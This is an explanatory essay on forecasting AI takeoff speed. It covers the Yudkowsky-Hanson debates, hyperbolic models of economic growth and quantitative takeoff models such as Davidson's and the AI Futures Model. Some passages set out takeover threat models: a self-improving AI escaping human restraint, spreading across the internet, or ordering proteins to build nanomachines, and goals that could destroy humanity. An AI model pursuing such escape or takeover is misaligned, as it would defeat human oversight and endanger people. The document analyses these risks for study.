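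Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about prehistory. Yudkowsky pointed to the sudden rise of the Cro-Magnons, the early modern humans of Europe. Hanson said that even the sharpest changes of that kind had raised the growth rate, whereas Yudkowsky was predicting a jump in the level. The number of Cro-Magnons, Hanson noted, had not increased a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky agreed about the numbers but thought them irrelevant, because evolution had made people smarter and they had then increased their population and culture without being able to make themselves smarter still.

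By the second week, Hanson and Yudkowsky were clearly predicting different things. Hanson asked for the best argument for "explosive growth", which he defined as sudden, very rapid growth of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied, as quoted in Hanson's message of 18 September, "I don't know or care about 'very rapid world economic growth'." He hypothesized that an AI would move very fast from about five times human intelligence to billions of times, acquiring nanotechnology (machines that build things molecule by molecule) along the way. Hanson objected that "billions of times" had no clear meaning, since computers already beat people at arithmetic by such factors. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income it can earn. Income is measurable, but it would not reflect the intelligence of an AI that improved itself privately before it sold anything.

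### The missing decade

The two positions had moved closer on growth by March 2000. In *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, Hanson (2000) circulated his growth-mode forecast and said that it basically predicted a singularity within a century. Yudkowsky (1999) had already remarked that he and Hanson stood at opposite ends of the Extropians' spectrum and that an average person would hardly see the difference. They still disagreed about whether the transition would be long enough to show up in economic statistics.

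Eugene Leitl, another contributor, expected a long transitional disequilibrium and warned in August 1999 that people might not survive the upheaval. Yudkowsky called the prediction untrue, arguing that given a seed AI, a worldwide network and one badly secured nanotechnology laboratory, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". Yudkowsky (2000) allowed for a slower case in *The Singularitarian Principles*, writing that if the transition happened in public and lasted longer than milliseconds, "It'll be a madhouse." In 1998 he had listed a society unbalanced by technology as one factor in the outcome, separate from the AI's own path.

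Yudkowsky expected a fast takeoff throughout these years, but he went from treating it as a reason to hurry to being alarmed by it. In March 1999 den Otter quoted him as giving humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving. Yudkowsky thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI and expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, so he wanted superhuman intelligence as soon as possible. Neither forecast came true. By December 2004 he regretted having believed that superintelligence would inevitably be benevolent. He now thought survival required somebody to build an AI with safe goals, which he called Friendly AI, before somebody else "hacks together" one that merely improved itself, and he believed the safe kind was harder to build.

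In the 2004 message, Yudkowsky replied to an essay by Justin Corwin on the economic impact of AI, posted to another mailing list, SL4. Corwin argued that limits on computing power would slow AI enough to give investors some years to judge its products in ordinary economic terms. Yudkowsky answered that there would be a "nice little decade" of profits only if AI kept pace with the computers people made. If an AI still below human level became able to improve itself, "this decade does not exist". The AI could also cross the threshold by spreading across the internet, or by earning a billion dollars and prompting its owners to buy it a supercomputer.

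Yudkowsky accepted that AI might go through plateaus and breakthroughs when its ability is plotted against hardware and knowledge. He said that a graph of ability against time would look different, because the AI's ability helps determine how quickly it gains hardware and knowledge. Corwin's essay did not mention self-improvement. Yudkowsky thought this made its forecast wrong about the period that mattered most, when people would supposedly have "plenty of time to see threats coming".

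### One project or the whole economy

This view assumes that one AI can get far ahead of everyone else. In January 2004 Metzger argued on the SL4 mailing list that AIs would compete under natural selection as long as resources were limited. Yudkowsky replied that selection also requires frequent deaths and many competitors. A single dominant AI would have no competitors, so their disagreement depended on whether one AI would become dominant.

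Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this at length on a blog in 2008. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson's picture as similar to the Industrial Revolution, in which various people improved various technologies and each advance gave others something to build on. In *Fund UberTool?*, which opens the book version of the debate, Hanson considered tools that help to improve one another. If tool A helps to make a better B, and B a better A, both can improve unusually quickly for a while, but such bursts usually run out soon.

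A rough calculation shows what it would take for one AI to pull far ahead of its rivals. Suppose the AI does 1 per cent of the research that improves it, and the rest of the world does 99 per cent. If its ability doubles, it improves only 1 per cent faster. At a hundred times its original ability, it improves about twice as fast as at the start. At ten thousand times, it improves about a hundred times as fast, almost entirely through its own work. Hanson's case is strongest in the early stretch, when the AI has to grow a hundredfold mainly on other people's research, which its rivals can use too.

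Yudkowsky rejects the assumption that contributions add up. He argues that no number of chimpanzees can do a human's intellectual work, even though a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. He therefore expects better-designed minds to matter more than faster or larger ones, and all of these to matter more than extra copies. Hanson's formal model of machine intelligence counts only copies. After reading a draft, Hanson replied that leaving a factor out of a model does not mean considering it negligible.

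Yudkowsky also expects a self-improving AI to prefer gains it can make on its own. A chip factory might multiply an investment by 100 in one year, while a change to the AI's own code might yield 0.1 per cent in an hour. If the AI could find such a change every hour, with each gain building on the last, its ability would grow more than 6,000-fold within the year. It would need neither suppliers nor customers, and it would keep the benefits. Yudkowsky acknowledges that real code has limits, so the example shows why an AI would start with its own program but not how far that would take it.

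### The Lucas critique

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper takes its main objection to growth curves from economics. After the war, economists noticed that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher, a relation called the Phillips curve. Governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting a little more inflation. In 1976 Robert Lucas explained why that had stopped working. The data behind the curve came from a time when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to moderate inflation. When it stopped, people changed their expectations and the curve shifted.

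Suppose workers and employers agree on wages expecting prices to rise by 2 per cent, but prices rise by 6 per cent. Labour becomes about 4 per cent cheaper relative to what firms sell, so they hire more people. The following year the workers demand 6 per cent more, and the extra hiring stops even though the inflation continues. Lucas concluded that a fitted trend can fail when the process that produced it changes. Predicting the effect of such a change requires a model of how people make decisions.

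Yudkowsky applies this to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular interval, which he takes to be 18 months. He once asked Ray Kurzweil why a chart of the trend continued at the same rate beyond the point where a $1,000 computer had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil suggested that designing chips might get harder at the same rate as the designers got cleverer. Yudkowsky saw no reason for the two rates to match. Signals in the brain travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so he thinks minds a million times faster than ours are physically possible. Such minds would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds, so it would be strange if they still needed 18 months for each generation of chips.

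Hanson defended his position with the outside view, the psychologists' term for predicting from how similar cases turned out. For example, people who plan their Christmas shopping in detail expect to finish earlier than they do, and would predict better by asking when they finished last year. Hanson wrote in 2008 that new theories are far too easy to invent, and that we should test them on things we know well before using them on things we don't. Yudkowsky answered that the method works for shopping because this Christmas resembles the last. For the singularity, people disagree about which cases are similar. Kurzweil uses Moore's law, and Hanson uses farming and industry. Another writer chose beliefs in a coming new world, none of which have come true so far.

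The critique is strongest against forecasts that extend a single trend, but Hanson's forecast already includes a sharp change in the growth rate. When Leitl wrote in October 2000 that every physical system eventually leaves the range in which an equation fits it, Hanson replied, "Yes, of course". Lucas's point applies to Hanson only if something stayed fixed through all the earlier changes and would not stay fixed through the next. Yudkowsky proposes the design of the brain. This fits the shifts to farming and industry, but the first speed-up in Hanson's series, from the growth of animal brains to hunting, involved new brains and was similar in size to the others. Yudkowsky would answer that those brains had not designed themselves. If that difference matters, history has no example of what he predicts, and showing that the fitted curve is unreliable does not establish how fast the next change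 will be.

### Why the leader's goals would matter most

If one system did gain a decisive lead, people could no longer restrain or punish it. In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky concludes that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine what happens to life that began on Earth. World product might rise just as fast under an AI that valued people as under one that had no use for them. Yudkowsky also expects little advance warning from world product.

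Yudkowsky gives two reasons to doubt that an AI's goals would be good by default. An extremely capable AI could have almost any goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. And nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy, some of which people are using or are made of. An AI could therefore destroy humanity without any hostility. Yudkowsky does not think a fast takeoff must end this way, because programmers could in principle choose an AI's goals and keep them stable as it improved itself. He thinks the outcome would depend more on whether they had done this if the returns to self-improvement were larger.

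How important any one AI's goals are depends on how far ahead of the others it is. If several AIs were similarly strong, each would have to take account of the others and of whatever people could still do, so competition and law, which Hanson relies on, would continue to matter. The dispute over local growth is therefore also about how humanity could survive.

### From "could break" to "will break quickly"

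Showing that a trend could break does not show how quickly it would. Yudkowsky's 2013 paper contains a good illustration, although he warns against treating it as an argument by analogy. In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction made by people. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the reaction doubled only every two minutes because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late, from fission products that took time to break down. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to give a factor of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay gave Fermi time to shut the reaction down.

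A self-improving AI would likewise need both a large enough return on each gain and a short enough generation time. In his versions of the hypothesis, Yudkowsky writes much more about the return than about the generation time.

| Version | Where the rapid climb begins | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| *Staring Into The Singularity*, 1996 | Human-equivalent computers | Four years |
| *Singularity Analysis*, 1998 | Below human level, after the AI understands its own architecture | A "sharp snap", with no figure |
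| Message that Hanson quoted, September 1998 | About five times human intelligence | "Very fast" |
| Reply to Leitl, 1999 | A seed AI with access to a nanotechnology laboratory | Too short for panic |
| Reply to Corwin, 2004 | Below human level | Immediate |
| *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, 2013 | Self-improvement that no longer levels off | Seconds, days, months or years to superintelligence |

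Only the first version calculates a duration, using the series that he later called half-serious. The range in the last row covers both hard and soft takeoffs. A climb of several years would leave time for at least some laws and defences, contrary to the hypothesis.

Hanson had identified this gap by the end of the 1998 exchange. On 25 September, in the thread *Professional intuitions*, Yudkowsky dismissed all simple quantitative models, including his own. He asked why a civilisation with nanotechnology would "go slowly just to obey some equation derived from agriculture". Hanson replied that a claim about speed has to refer to time, so Yudkowsky would have to say how fast the opportunities would arrive and how fast anyone could take them. He added that if nothing in the past resembled superintelligence, as Yudkowsky maintained, Yudkowsky had no grounds for calling it fast either.

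Yudkowsky then imagined a planet falling into the Sun. Its inhabitants have only ever seen ice melt and water evaporate, so they see no reason to expect the whole planet to vaporise. Hanson accepted that sudden catastrophes happen, but said they are rare enough that predicting one requires a concrete argument. On the falling planet, he thought, a record of rising temperatures would get everyone's attention, and a simulation based on well-understood physics would be even more persuasive.

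The 2013 paper offers part of such an argument. It describes an AI that orders custom proteins from laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses them to build its first molecular machines. It also points out that an AI that would need centuries to become superintelligent may not matter, because other people will keep starting new projects and a faster one will overtake it. If a hundred independent projects each have a 1 per cent chance of being fast, the chance that at least one is fast is 63 per cent, but adding projects doesn't help if no design can be fast.

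Yudkowsky conceded in the paper that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions, and he presented the speed of an intelligence explosion as an open problem. He proposed that each side write down curves, specific enough for past observations to refute, showing how much more ability it expects from a given investment in hardware, speed or better algorithms. The same set of curves would have to fit chess programs, chip design and human evolution.

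## The view that the curve only marks where it stops applying

A growth curve that runs to infinity must fail before it gets there, because nothing real becomes infinite. Several people who built or reviewed such curves treat that failure as the most useful thing about them. They think a long-run model can show that one way of growing is ending, and roughly when, but not what happens next. Hanson instead extends his formula through the next transition. Their view gives Yudkowsky little support, since a slowdown could follow the curve's failure as easily as an explosion could.

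### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

Michael Kremer's 1993 model gives a reason for growth to accelerate, and Sandberg sets out its equations. People produce output Y from technology A and labour L:

Y = Y₀ · (A · L)^(1−α)

Here α lies between 0 and 1. Land is fixed, so doubling the number of people less than doubles the harvest.

Kremer then assumes that income per person stays at subsistence. If harvests improve, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person falls back to that level. Holding Y/L constant makes the population proportional to A^((1−α)/α). If α is one third, the exponent is 2, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 2 per cent more people.

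The last assumption is that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and that everyone can use what anyone invents. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, so the growth rate of A is B · L, where B is a constant. Putting the three assumptions together gives

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α] · L²

This is hyperbolic growth with r equal to 2. The population is inversely proportional to the time left until it reaches infinity, so it doubles each time the remaining time halves. Kremer checked this against population estimates going back a million years and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in proportion to the population.

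The loop depends on people turning extra income into extra children. If they stop, better technology makes them richer instead of more numerous, and the equation no longer applies.

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot published their forecast of infinite population in 1960, long before Kremer offered this explanation. According to Korotayev's *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution*, they used figures for the years 1 to 1958 and calculated that population would become infinite at 2026.87, or mid-November 2026. They chose the exact day, 13 November, as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

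The table uses a simplified version of their curve, in which the population is 200 billion divided by the years left until 2026.87. *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives the dates when the population reached each billion from one to six.

| Year | Actual population (billions) | Population on the curve (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1804 | 1 | 0.9 |
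| 1927 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1960 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 1987 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 1999 | 6 | 7.3 |
| 2011 | 7 | 13 |
| 2022 | 8 | 46 |

By 2022 the curve gave almost six times the actual population. It still matched the total in 1987, but growth had by then been slower than the curve implied for years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, dates the peak in the population's growth rate to 1968, at 2.1 per cent a year, and notes that the rate has since halved. To stay on the curve in 1987, the population would have had to grow by 2.5 per cent a year, and faster each year after that. It grew by about 1.5 per cent a year over the next twelve years. Anyone who checked only the total would have noticed the slowdown about two decades late.

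Hyperbolic growth ended because people began having fewer children as they grew richer. Coefficient Giving dates this change to about 1880 in the leading economies. Poorer countries followed later. Von Foerster's curve correctly implied that hyperbolic growth could not last, but it contained no information about birth rates, so it could not have shown that the end would be gradual and harmless. One reply in the online discussion of *Modeling the Human Trajectory* calls this breakdown the natural fate of models of early growth, and notes that Kremer simply adjusted his model to allow for it.

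### Infinity as a sign of a new regime

Johansen and Sornette gave the fullest statement of this view. They start from the logistic equation, in which a population levels off as it approaches the number its environment can support. People can raise that number by inventing things. If it rises more than in proportion to the population, growth never levels off, and the population in the model reaches infinity at a finite date.

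They fitted curves of this kind to two thousand years of world population and world product, and to stock market indices. A plain curve through the population data reached infinity in 2078. They then added waves that shorten as the date approaches, a pattern they knew from studies of cracking materials and market crashes, and the date moved to 2056. After repeating the fit with points removed from either end of the data, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

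They did not expect infinite population in 2052. In their view, infinities in equations do not occur in nature but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare the world to a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised equations, the coin makes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up in the same way until air drag and friction with the table stop it, just before the moment the equations predict.

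On their account, the slowdown in population growth showed that friction had already begun. They put the peak of the growth rate in 1970, about 80 years before the predicted infinity, and called the transition sharp because 80 years is only 4 per cent of the two thousand years they studied, though it is a lifetime for anyone living through it. Their equation has no term for friction, so they got the figure by looking up when growth had peaked. The equation would have reached infinity at the same date if the transition had taken only 80 days.

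Removing the infinity from a model does not make its transitions gentle. Sandberg describes a 1979 model by Rein Taagepera in which technology improves at the rate

h · [P / (U + P)]^m

where P is the population and U is a fixed population size. While P is far below U, more people mean faster progress, much as in Kremer's model. Once P is far above U, the rate levels off at h. With m equal to 1, for example, progress runs at 9 per cent of its maximum when P is a tenth of U, and at 91 per cent when P is ten times U. The population also uses up resources that it cannot replace, although better technology reduces the waste.

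Growth in this model is hyperbolic at first, and then depends on which limit the population reaches first. If resources run short, the population levels off and probably declines. If the population passes U while resources remain, it keeps growing at an accelerating rate but never becomes infinite. Taagepera noted that the shifts from one mode to another are crises and may take very little time, so a model that stays within all physical limits can still include a dangerous period.

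### The exchange of October 2000

Johansen and Sornette's paper reached the Extropians in the autumn of 2000. On 3 October, Finney (2000), in *Financial singularity*, called its conclusion "a letdown". After many pages of curves going to infinity, the paper offered two scenarios. Either humanity would nearly destroy itself through ecological disaster, or it would limit its population and live in "balanced symbiosis with nature". Finney objected that the paper did not consider that output might really rise to unheard-of levels within a few decades. He also suspected that a curve with so many adjustable parameters would fit almost anything.

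Eugene Leitl replied that there was "no magic in equations" and that they all stop fitting sooner or later. Hanson agreed but thought Leitl had missed Finney's point that Johansen and Sornette never considered whether their model might keep working for a while. Hanson compared this to Moore discovering his law and then concluding that it was about to stop holding.

The fall in population growth since 1970 gave Johansen and Sornette reason to think their curve was already failing. Later output figures also support them. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the past half-century has lagged far behind the long-run accelerating trend. World product took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, longer than the roughly 15 years Hanson had observed around 2000.

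Finney's argument about what would come next was stronger. If the curve cannot describe the new regime, it gives no reason to expect ecological collapse or harmony with nature rather than very fast growth. Johansen and Sornette must have drawn those scenarios from other beliefs about the world.

His suspicion about parameters applies more widely. Johansen and Sornette's curve with waves has seven adjustable numbers. Hanson's preferred formula has eight, made up of a size and a growth rate for each of three growth modes and one parameter for each of the two transitions between them. A simple hyperbola has only two or three, which may partly explain why its error on Hanson's data is 10 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent for the growth modes.

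The hyperbola's date is a more serious problem, because the curve reached infinity in 2004, four years after the data ended. A curve like von Foerster's grows by 25 per cent a year four years before it reaches infinity, but the real economy was growing by less than 5 per cent in 2000. This counts heavily against a single hyperbola through two million years of history, but less against acceleration in general. *A note on historical economic growth* allows that the speed-up of the past two centuries could be either continuous acceleration or a new growth mode.

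### Roodman's random shocks

David Roodman wanted to know how far chance could explain the gaps between a hyperbola and the record. In Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he starts with a hyperbolic model of world product and adds a random shock at every instant. Put informally, the growth rate of world product Y is

s · Y^B + δ + a random shock

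The first term makes a bigger economy grow faster, and δ allows for wear and loss. A shock affects everything after it. If an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, inventions that depend on the wheel come later too.

Roodman prefers a fit to data from 10,000 BC onwards, which gives B a value of 0.55. Each doubling of world product then raises its growth rate by about 46 per cent. He used the fitted model to simulate thousands of alternative histories. In a set of twenty, output goes to infinity before 3000 BC in one history and has still not done so by AD 5000 in others. When the simulations start from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

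Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but the chance of never reaching it came out at about 1 in 10^69. That number doesn't measure humanity's chance of avoiding disaster, because the model spreads its shocks over every instant and so leaves out a single enormous blow such as a nuclear war. Output can dwindle towards nothing in the model, but in practice only while the economy is tiny. When he included data back to a million years BC, the simulated economy of that time had a 98 per cent chance of never taking off.

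The model is more informative about whether a particular period was unusual. Roodman fitted it to the data up to 1700 and simulated the years to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in 95 per cent of the simulations. He repeated the test for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and both results were above the 90th percentile. If the model were correct, the chance of three such results in a row would be about one in a thousand. Growth since 1990 has been somewhat lower than the model predicts. Roodman concluded that the industrial revolution broke with the past, and that his model is not flexible enough to account for such large and sudden events.

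It could not have shown how such an event unfolds in any case. The data contain no observation between 1700 and 1820, so they could miss a five-year upheaval in that period entirely. Even for recent decades, Roodman prefers one figure every ten years, because yearly figures mix short-term ups and downs into the long-run trend. With the series that starts a million years ago, using yearly figures after 1950 gives a median date of infinity of 2060, while using ten-yearly figures gives 2041.

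Roodman agrees with Johansen and Sornette that a model that reaches infinity has left out something important, and one candidate he considers is delay. Suppose an economy has one unit each of technology, labour, machines and skills, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, it adds to every input an amount equal to its current output. Each input grows from 1 to 2, then 6, then 42. Output, which is technology multiplied by the combined effect of the other inputs, grows from 1 to 4, then 36, then 1,764. Output soon becomes enormous but never infinite, because each round takes a generation. Infinity appears only when the modeller assumes that inventions arrive continuously and spread instantly.

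Natural resources are another candidate. Roodman took a simulated economy that explodes and added a stock of resources that renews slowly and is used up by production. The explosion began about a thousand years earlier, but then resources collapsed and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the simulated people never change their behaviour as the danger grows. Still, both simulations accelerate towards the same kind of infinity before one of them collapses, so somebody who had only the record of accelerating output could not tell which economy they were living in.

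### Limits that economists choose

Many economists deliberately restrict their models to the long run. Trammell and Korinek, for example, leave transition dynamics out of their survey. They distinguish a Type I growth explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit but output is finite at every date, from a Type II explosion, in which output becomes infinite at a finite date. Their conclusions about wages describe where an economy is heading and don't cover workers who lose everything on the way there. This omission is not evidence that the transition is safe.

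Other economists go further and reject any equation that reaches infinity. Sandberg discusses an argument by Hakenes and Irmen about the equation dX/dt = gX^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge. If φ is above 1, knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date in the future. If φ is below 1, knowledge was zero at a finite date in the past. Hakenes and Irmen consider both implausible, which leaves only φ = 1, which gives steady exponential growth.

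Sandberg objects that this requires a simple equation to hold for all time. An equation with φ above 1 might describe the present and near future accurately but fail once a neglected factor took over. He compares it to theories of gravity, which also contain infinities. In Newton's theory, the force between two points becomes infinite as the distance between them approaches zero, yet the theory predicts the paths of planets very well. Sandberg would judge a growth model by how well it fits the past and present, away from the infinity.

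Steady growth also looks less like a safe default because Robert Solow's standard model produces it by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate for reasons outside the model. Roodman found that if technology and every other input depend on output, steady growth is essentially impossible, and the economy either explodes or decays. An economist who rejects the hyperbola because of its infinity and assumes steady growth instead is still relying on a convenient assumption.

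I think Sandberg's defence succeeds against Hakenes and Irmen.

This view gives much weaker grounds for relying on a hyperbola today. Astronomers can say where Newton's theory becomes inaccurate, and they have checked it thoroughly everywhere else. Nobody knew in advance where the population curve would fail, and it failed more than half a century before the date at which it goes to infinity. A hyperbola for world product has also done badly for decades on Sandberg's own test, which is whether the curve fits the present.

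The mechanism behind the curve may still operate after the curve stops applying. Coefficient Giving argues that AI could restore the feedback loop that broke when families became smaller. More ideas would again lead to more output, which would pay for AI systems that produce more ideas, as additional people once did. A forecaster using Kremer's model would then watch whether machines can replace researchers and how quickly output can pay for more machines. The model does not predict how long the change would take.

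Sandberg also doubts that historical data could support or refute an intelligence explosion, because fits to such data assume that whatever causes the singularity is a large process already under way. An AI that began to improve itself next year would not have affected world product over the past ten thousand years. When he wrote his survey, he found a notable lack of models of how an intelligence explosion could occur, and thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the field.

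## The view that the transition can be modelled directly

Several groups have since built the kind of model that Sandberg found missing. These models track AI's abilities, the computing power and research that improve them, and how much those improvements speed up further research.

### Christiano's doubling test

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is extremely good at a valuable task, somebody will probably build and use one that is slightly worse at it. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is very good at it. Each version would speed up research and the economy somewhat, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world that was already changing fast.

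The gap between chimpanzees and humans seems to count against this, since a modest change in brains had enormous results. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting the ancestors of either species for the ability to build technology, so large gains remained when that ability began to matter. AI developers look for useful abilities at every step, so they should leave fewer such gains behind.

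Christiano also proposed a test that counts takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year. The world economy's most recent doubling took 19 years, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than any growth on record.

A growth curve can go to infinity and still pass the test, which requires the first four-year doubling to end before the first one-year doubling begins. On the hyperbolic curve dx/dt = 0.03x^1.5, the four-year doubling ends 9.7 years before the infinity and the one-year doubling begins 3.4 years before it. With Kremer's exponent of 2, the gap between them shrinks to two years, and only an exponent above 3 fails the test. Hanson's 2004 illustration narrowly fails. If we calculate its path from the CES formula, the first one-year doubling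 begins in late 2043, about seven months before the first four-year doubling ends. Yet Hanson, like Christiano, expects many firms to advance together. The test classifies only the shape of the output curve, so it can't show whether one AI might pull far ahead of the rest, which Christiano and Yudkowsky debated in 2021.

Christiano now expects much less time. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. World output has never doubled in four years, so a takeover on that schedule would come before the four-year doubling that he uses as the marker in his own test.

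### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, published the first full model of the transition in 2023. It measures AI capability by effective compute, the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new method trains an equally good system with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled.

Davidson split cognitive work into many tasks and ranked them by the effective compute an AI would need to do them. The requirement for all the tasks came from estimates based on the human brain, a method taken from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors". The requirement for 20 per cent of them was lower, by a factor that the user can change. Takeoff in this model is the time between meeting the 20 per cent requirement and meeting the full one.

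The model then runs in a loop. Effective compute determines which tasks AI can do. AI that can do more tasks adds to the labour available for research, and research improves chips and software, with diminishing returns. Better chips and software raise effective compute, which lets AI do the next tasks in the order. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the model's core is three CES functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Hanson used a function of this type to join two growth modes. In this model, the functions describe how far progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others.

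Suppose that doing all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as doing a fifth of them. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, takeoff would last four years. If, after the first tenfold gain, AI's help with research raised growth to a hundredfold a year, the remaining thousandfold gain would take a year and a half, and the whole takeoff two and a half years.

Davidson's median estimate for the length of takeoff was about three years. He gave it roughly a one in four chance of taking less than a year and a four in five chance of taking less than ten. The period he estimated ends at about human-level ability, where takeoff in Vinge's sense begins.

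Newer data have moved the forecast earlier. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that Davidson's model originally predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything people can, would arrive in 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and with updated figures the median forecast is the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth in effective compute also shortens the takeoff, unless the gap between the two thresholds is larger than he thought.

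*GATE* (2025), a later model from the research group Epoch AI, uses the same method to set the requirement for AGI. It also includes limits on hardware efficiency and frictions in adjusting capital, so companies in the model need time to turn money into working data centres. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* had assumed no such delay. With *GATE*'s median parameters, AGI arrives in 2034. Both models continue past the point where AI does all AI research but, as the AI Futures Project observes, neither team claims to model that period well.

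### The AI Futures Model

Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead, Alex Kastner and Daniel Kokotajlo built the AI Futures Model to cover that later period too. In the first of its three stages, AI comes to do all of a leading company's coding. In the second, AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing promising directions and at picking and interpreting experiments, improves until it matches the best human researcher's. In the third, AI improves itself until it is a superintelligence, defined here as an AI whose lead over the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

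Two equations connect the stages:

E = C · S

dS/dt = S^(1−β) · T · X

E is effective compute, C is training compute and S is software efficiency. T is research taste, X is the rate at which the company completes experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves.

The rate at which the company gets through experiments, X, depends on both coding labour and the computing power available for them. Most of the model's bottlenecks enter here. Suppose AI does 90 per cent of coding tasks instantly and at no cost, and the human coders move to the remaining 10 per cent. With the model's default settings, coding output rises about 32-fold. The model takes the square root of this increase because many coders working at once get in one another's way, which leaves a 5.6-fold gain. Computing power has not increased, so if it has the same weight as labour, the company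 gets through experiments only about 2.2 times as fast.

Research taste does not run into the same limit, because a better choice of experiments gets more out of the same computers. In the model, T rises as a power m of effective compute. If C and X stay fixed, the second equation becomes

dS/dt = constant × S^(1+m−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation again, with r equal to 1 + m − β. Growth is hyperbolic if m is larger than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. The modellers call this case a "taste-only singularity".

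They summarise the result with b, the time each doubling of research speed takes divided by the time the previous one took. If only taste improves, the equations give b = 2^(β/m − 1). The same organisation's AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, relied on a takeoff model with b at about 0.7. In the new model's median case, b is about 1.2. The table shows how much this difference matters if the first doubling takes three months.

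| Doublings of research speed | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 8 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 10 | 10 months | 2.5 years | 6.5 years |
| 20 | 10 months | 5 years | 47 years |

Infinitely many doublings fit into ten months in the left-hand column, while progress in the right-hand column continues but keeps slowing. In 38 per cent of the model's simulations b was below 1, and in 17 per cent it was below 0.7.

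The full model predicts a faster transition than the table implies, because computing power keeps growing and better coding still helps a little. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a 26 per cent chance that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 per cent chance of under three years. In some simulations the explosion stopped before reaching superintelligence, which then required more computers. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30 and 60 per cent. He thought that AI would also speed up the design and production of chips, which the model omits, and that companies with abundant AI labour would switch to research that needs less computing power.

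In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a delay to its model. A better training method improves an AI only after somebody has trained a new system with it, so the model now simulates the training run of the leading system. This made takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that real research has further sequential steps that an idealised model leaves out, so he set a minimum takeoff of six months in a quarter of his simulations. He also capped takeoff at ten, five or two years in some simulations, because automating hardware research would make very long takeoffs unlikely.

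The model's start date for the transition is not very stable, despite its many equations. The original version extrapolated AI's time horizon, meaning the length of coding tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. METR, which measures time horizons, criticised this method in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). A single parameter, for whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last, could move the arrival of automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The modellers agreed that the method had huge weaknesses. By August they had two alternatives, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. To their surprise, all three methods gave similar dates, which they called a somewhat encouraging sign.

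### Feedback between kinds of research

The AI Futures Model concentrates on software research inside one company. Economists have asked what happens when progress in one kind of research also helps the others. They usually start from an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the stock of ideas or, in this context, the efficiency of AI software, and L is research labour. The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. A value of λ below 1 means researchers duplicate one another's work, and β again measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If the number of researchers stays fixed, growth in A slows.

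If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is C · A, because more efficient software runs more AI researchers on the same computers. Substituting this for L gives A an exponent of 1 + λ − β. Jones built his model around diminishing returns, but with this change it produces hyperbolic growth whenever λ is larger than β.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, extend this equation to a network of research sectors. Research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

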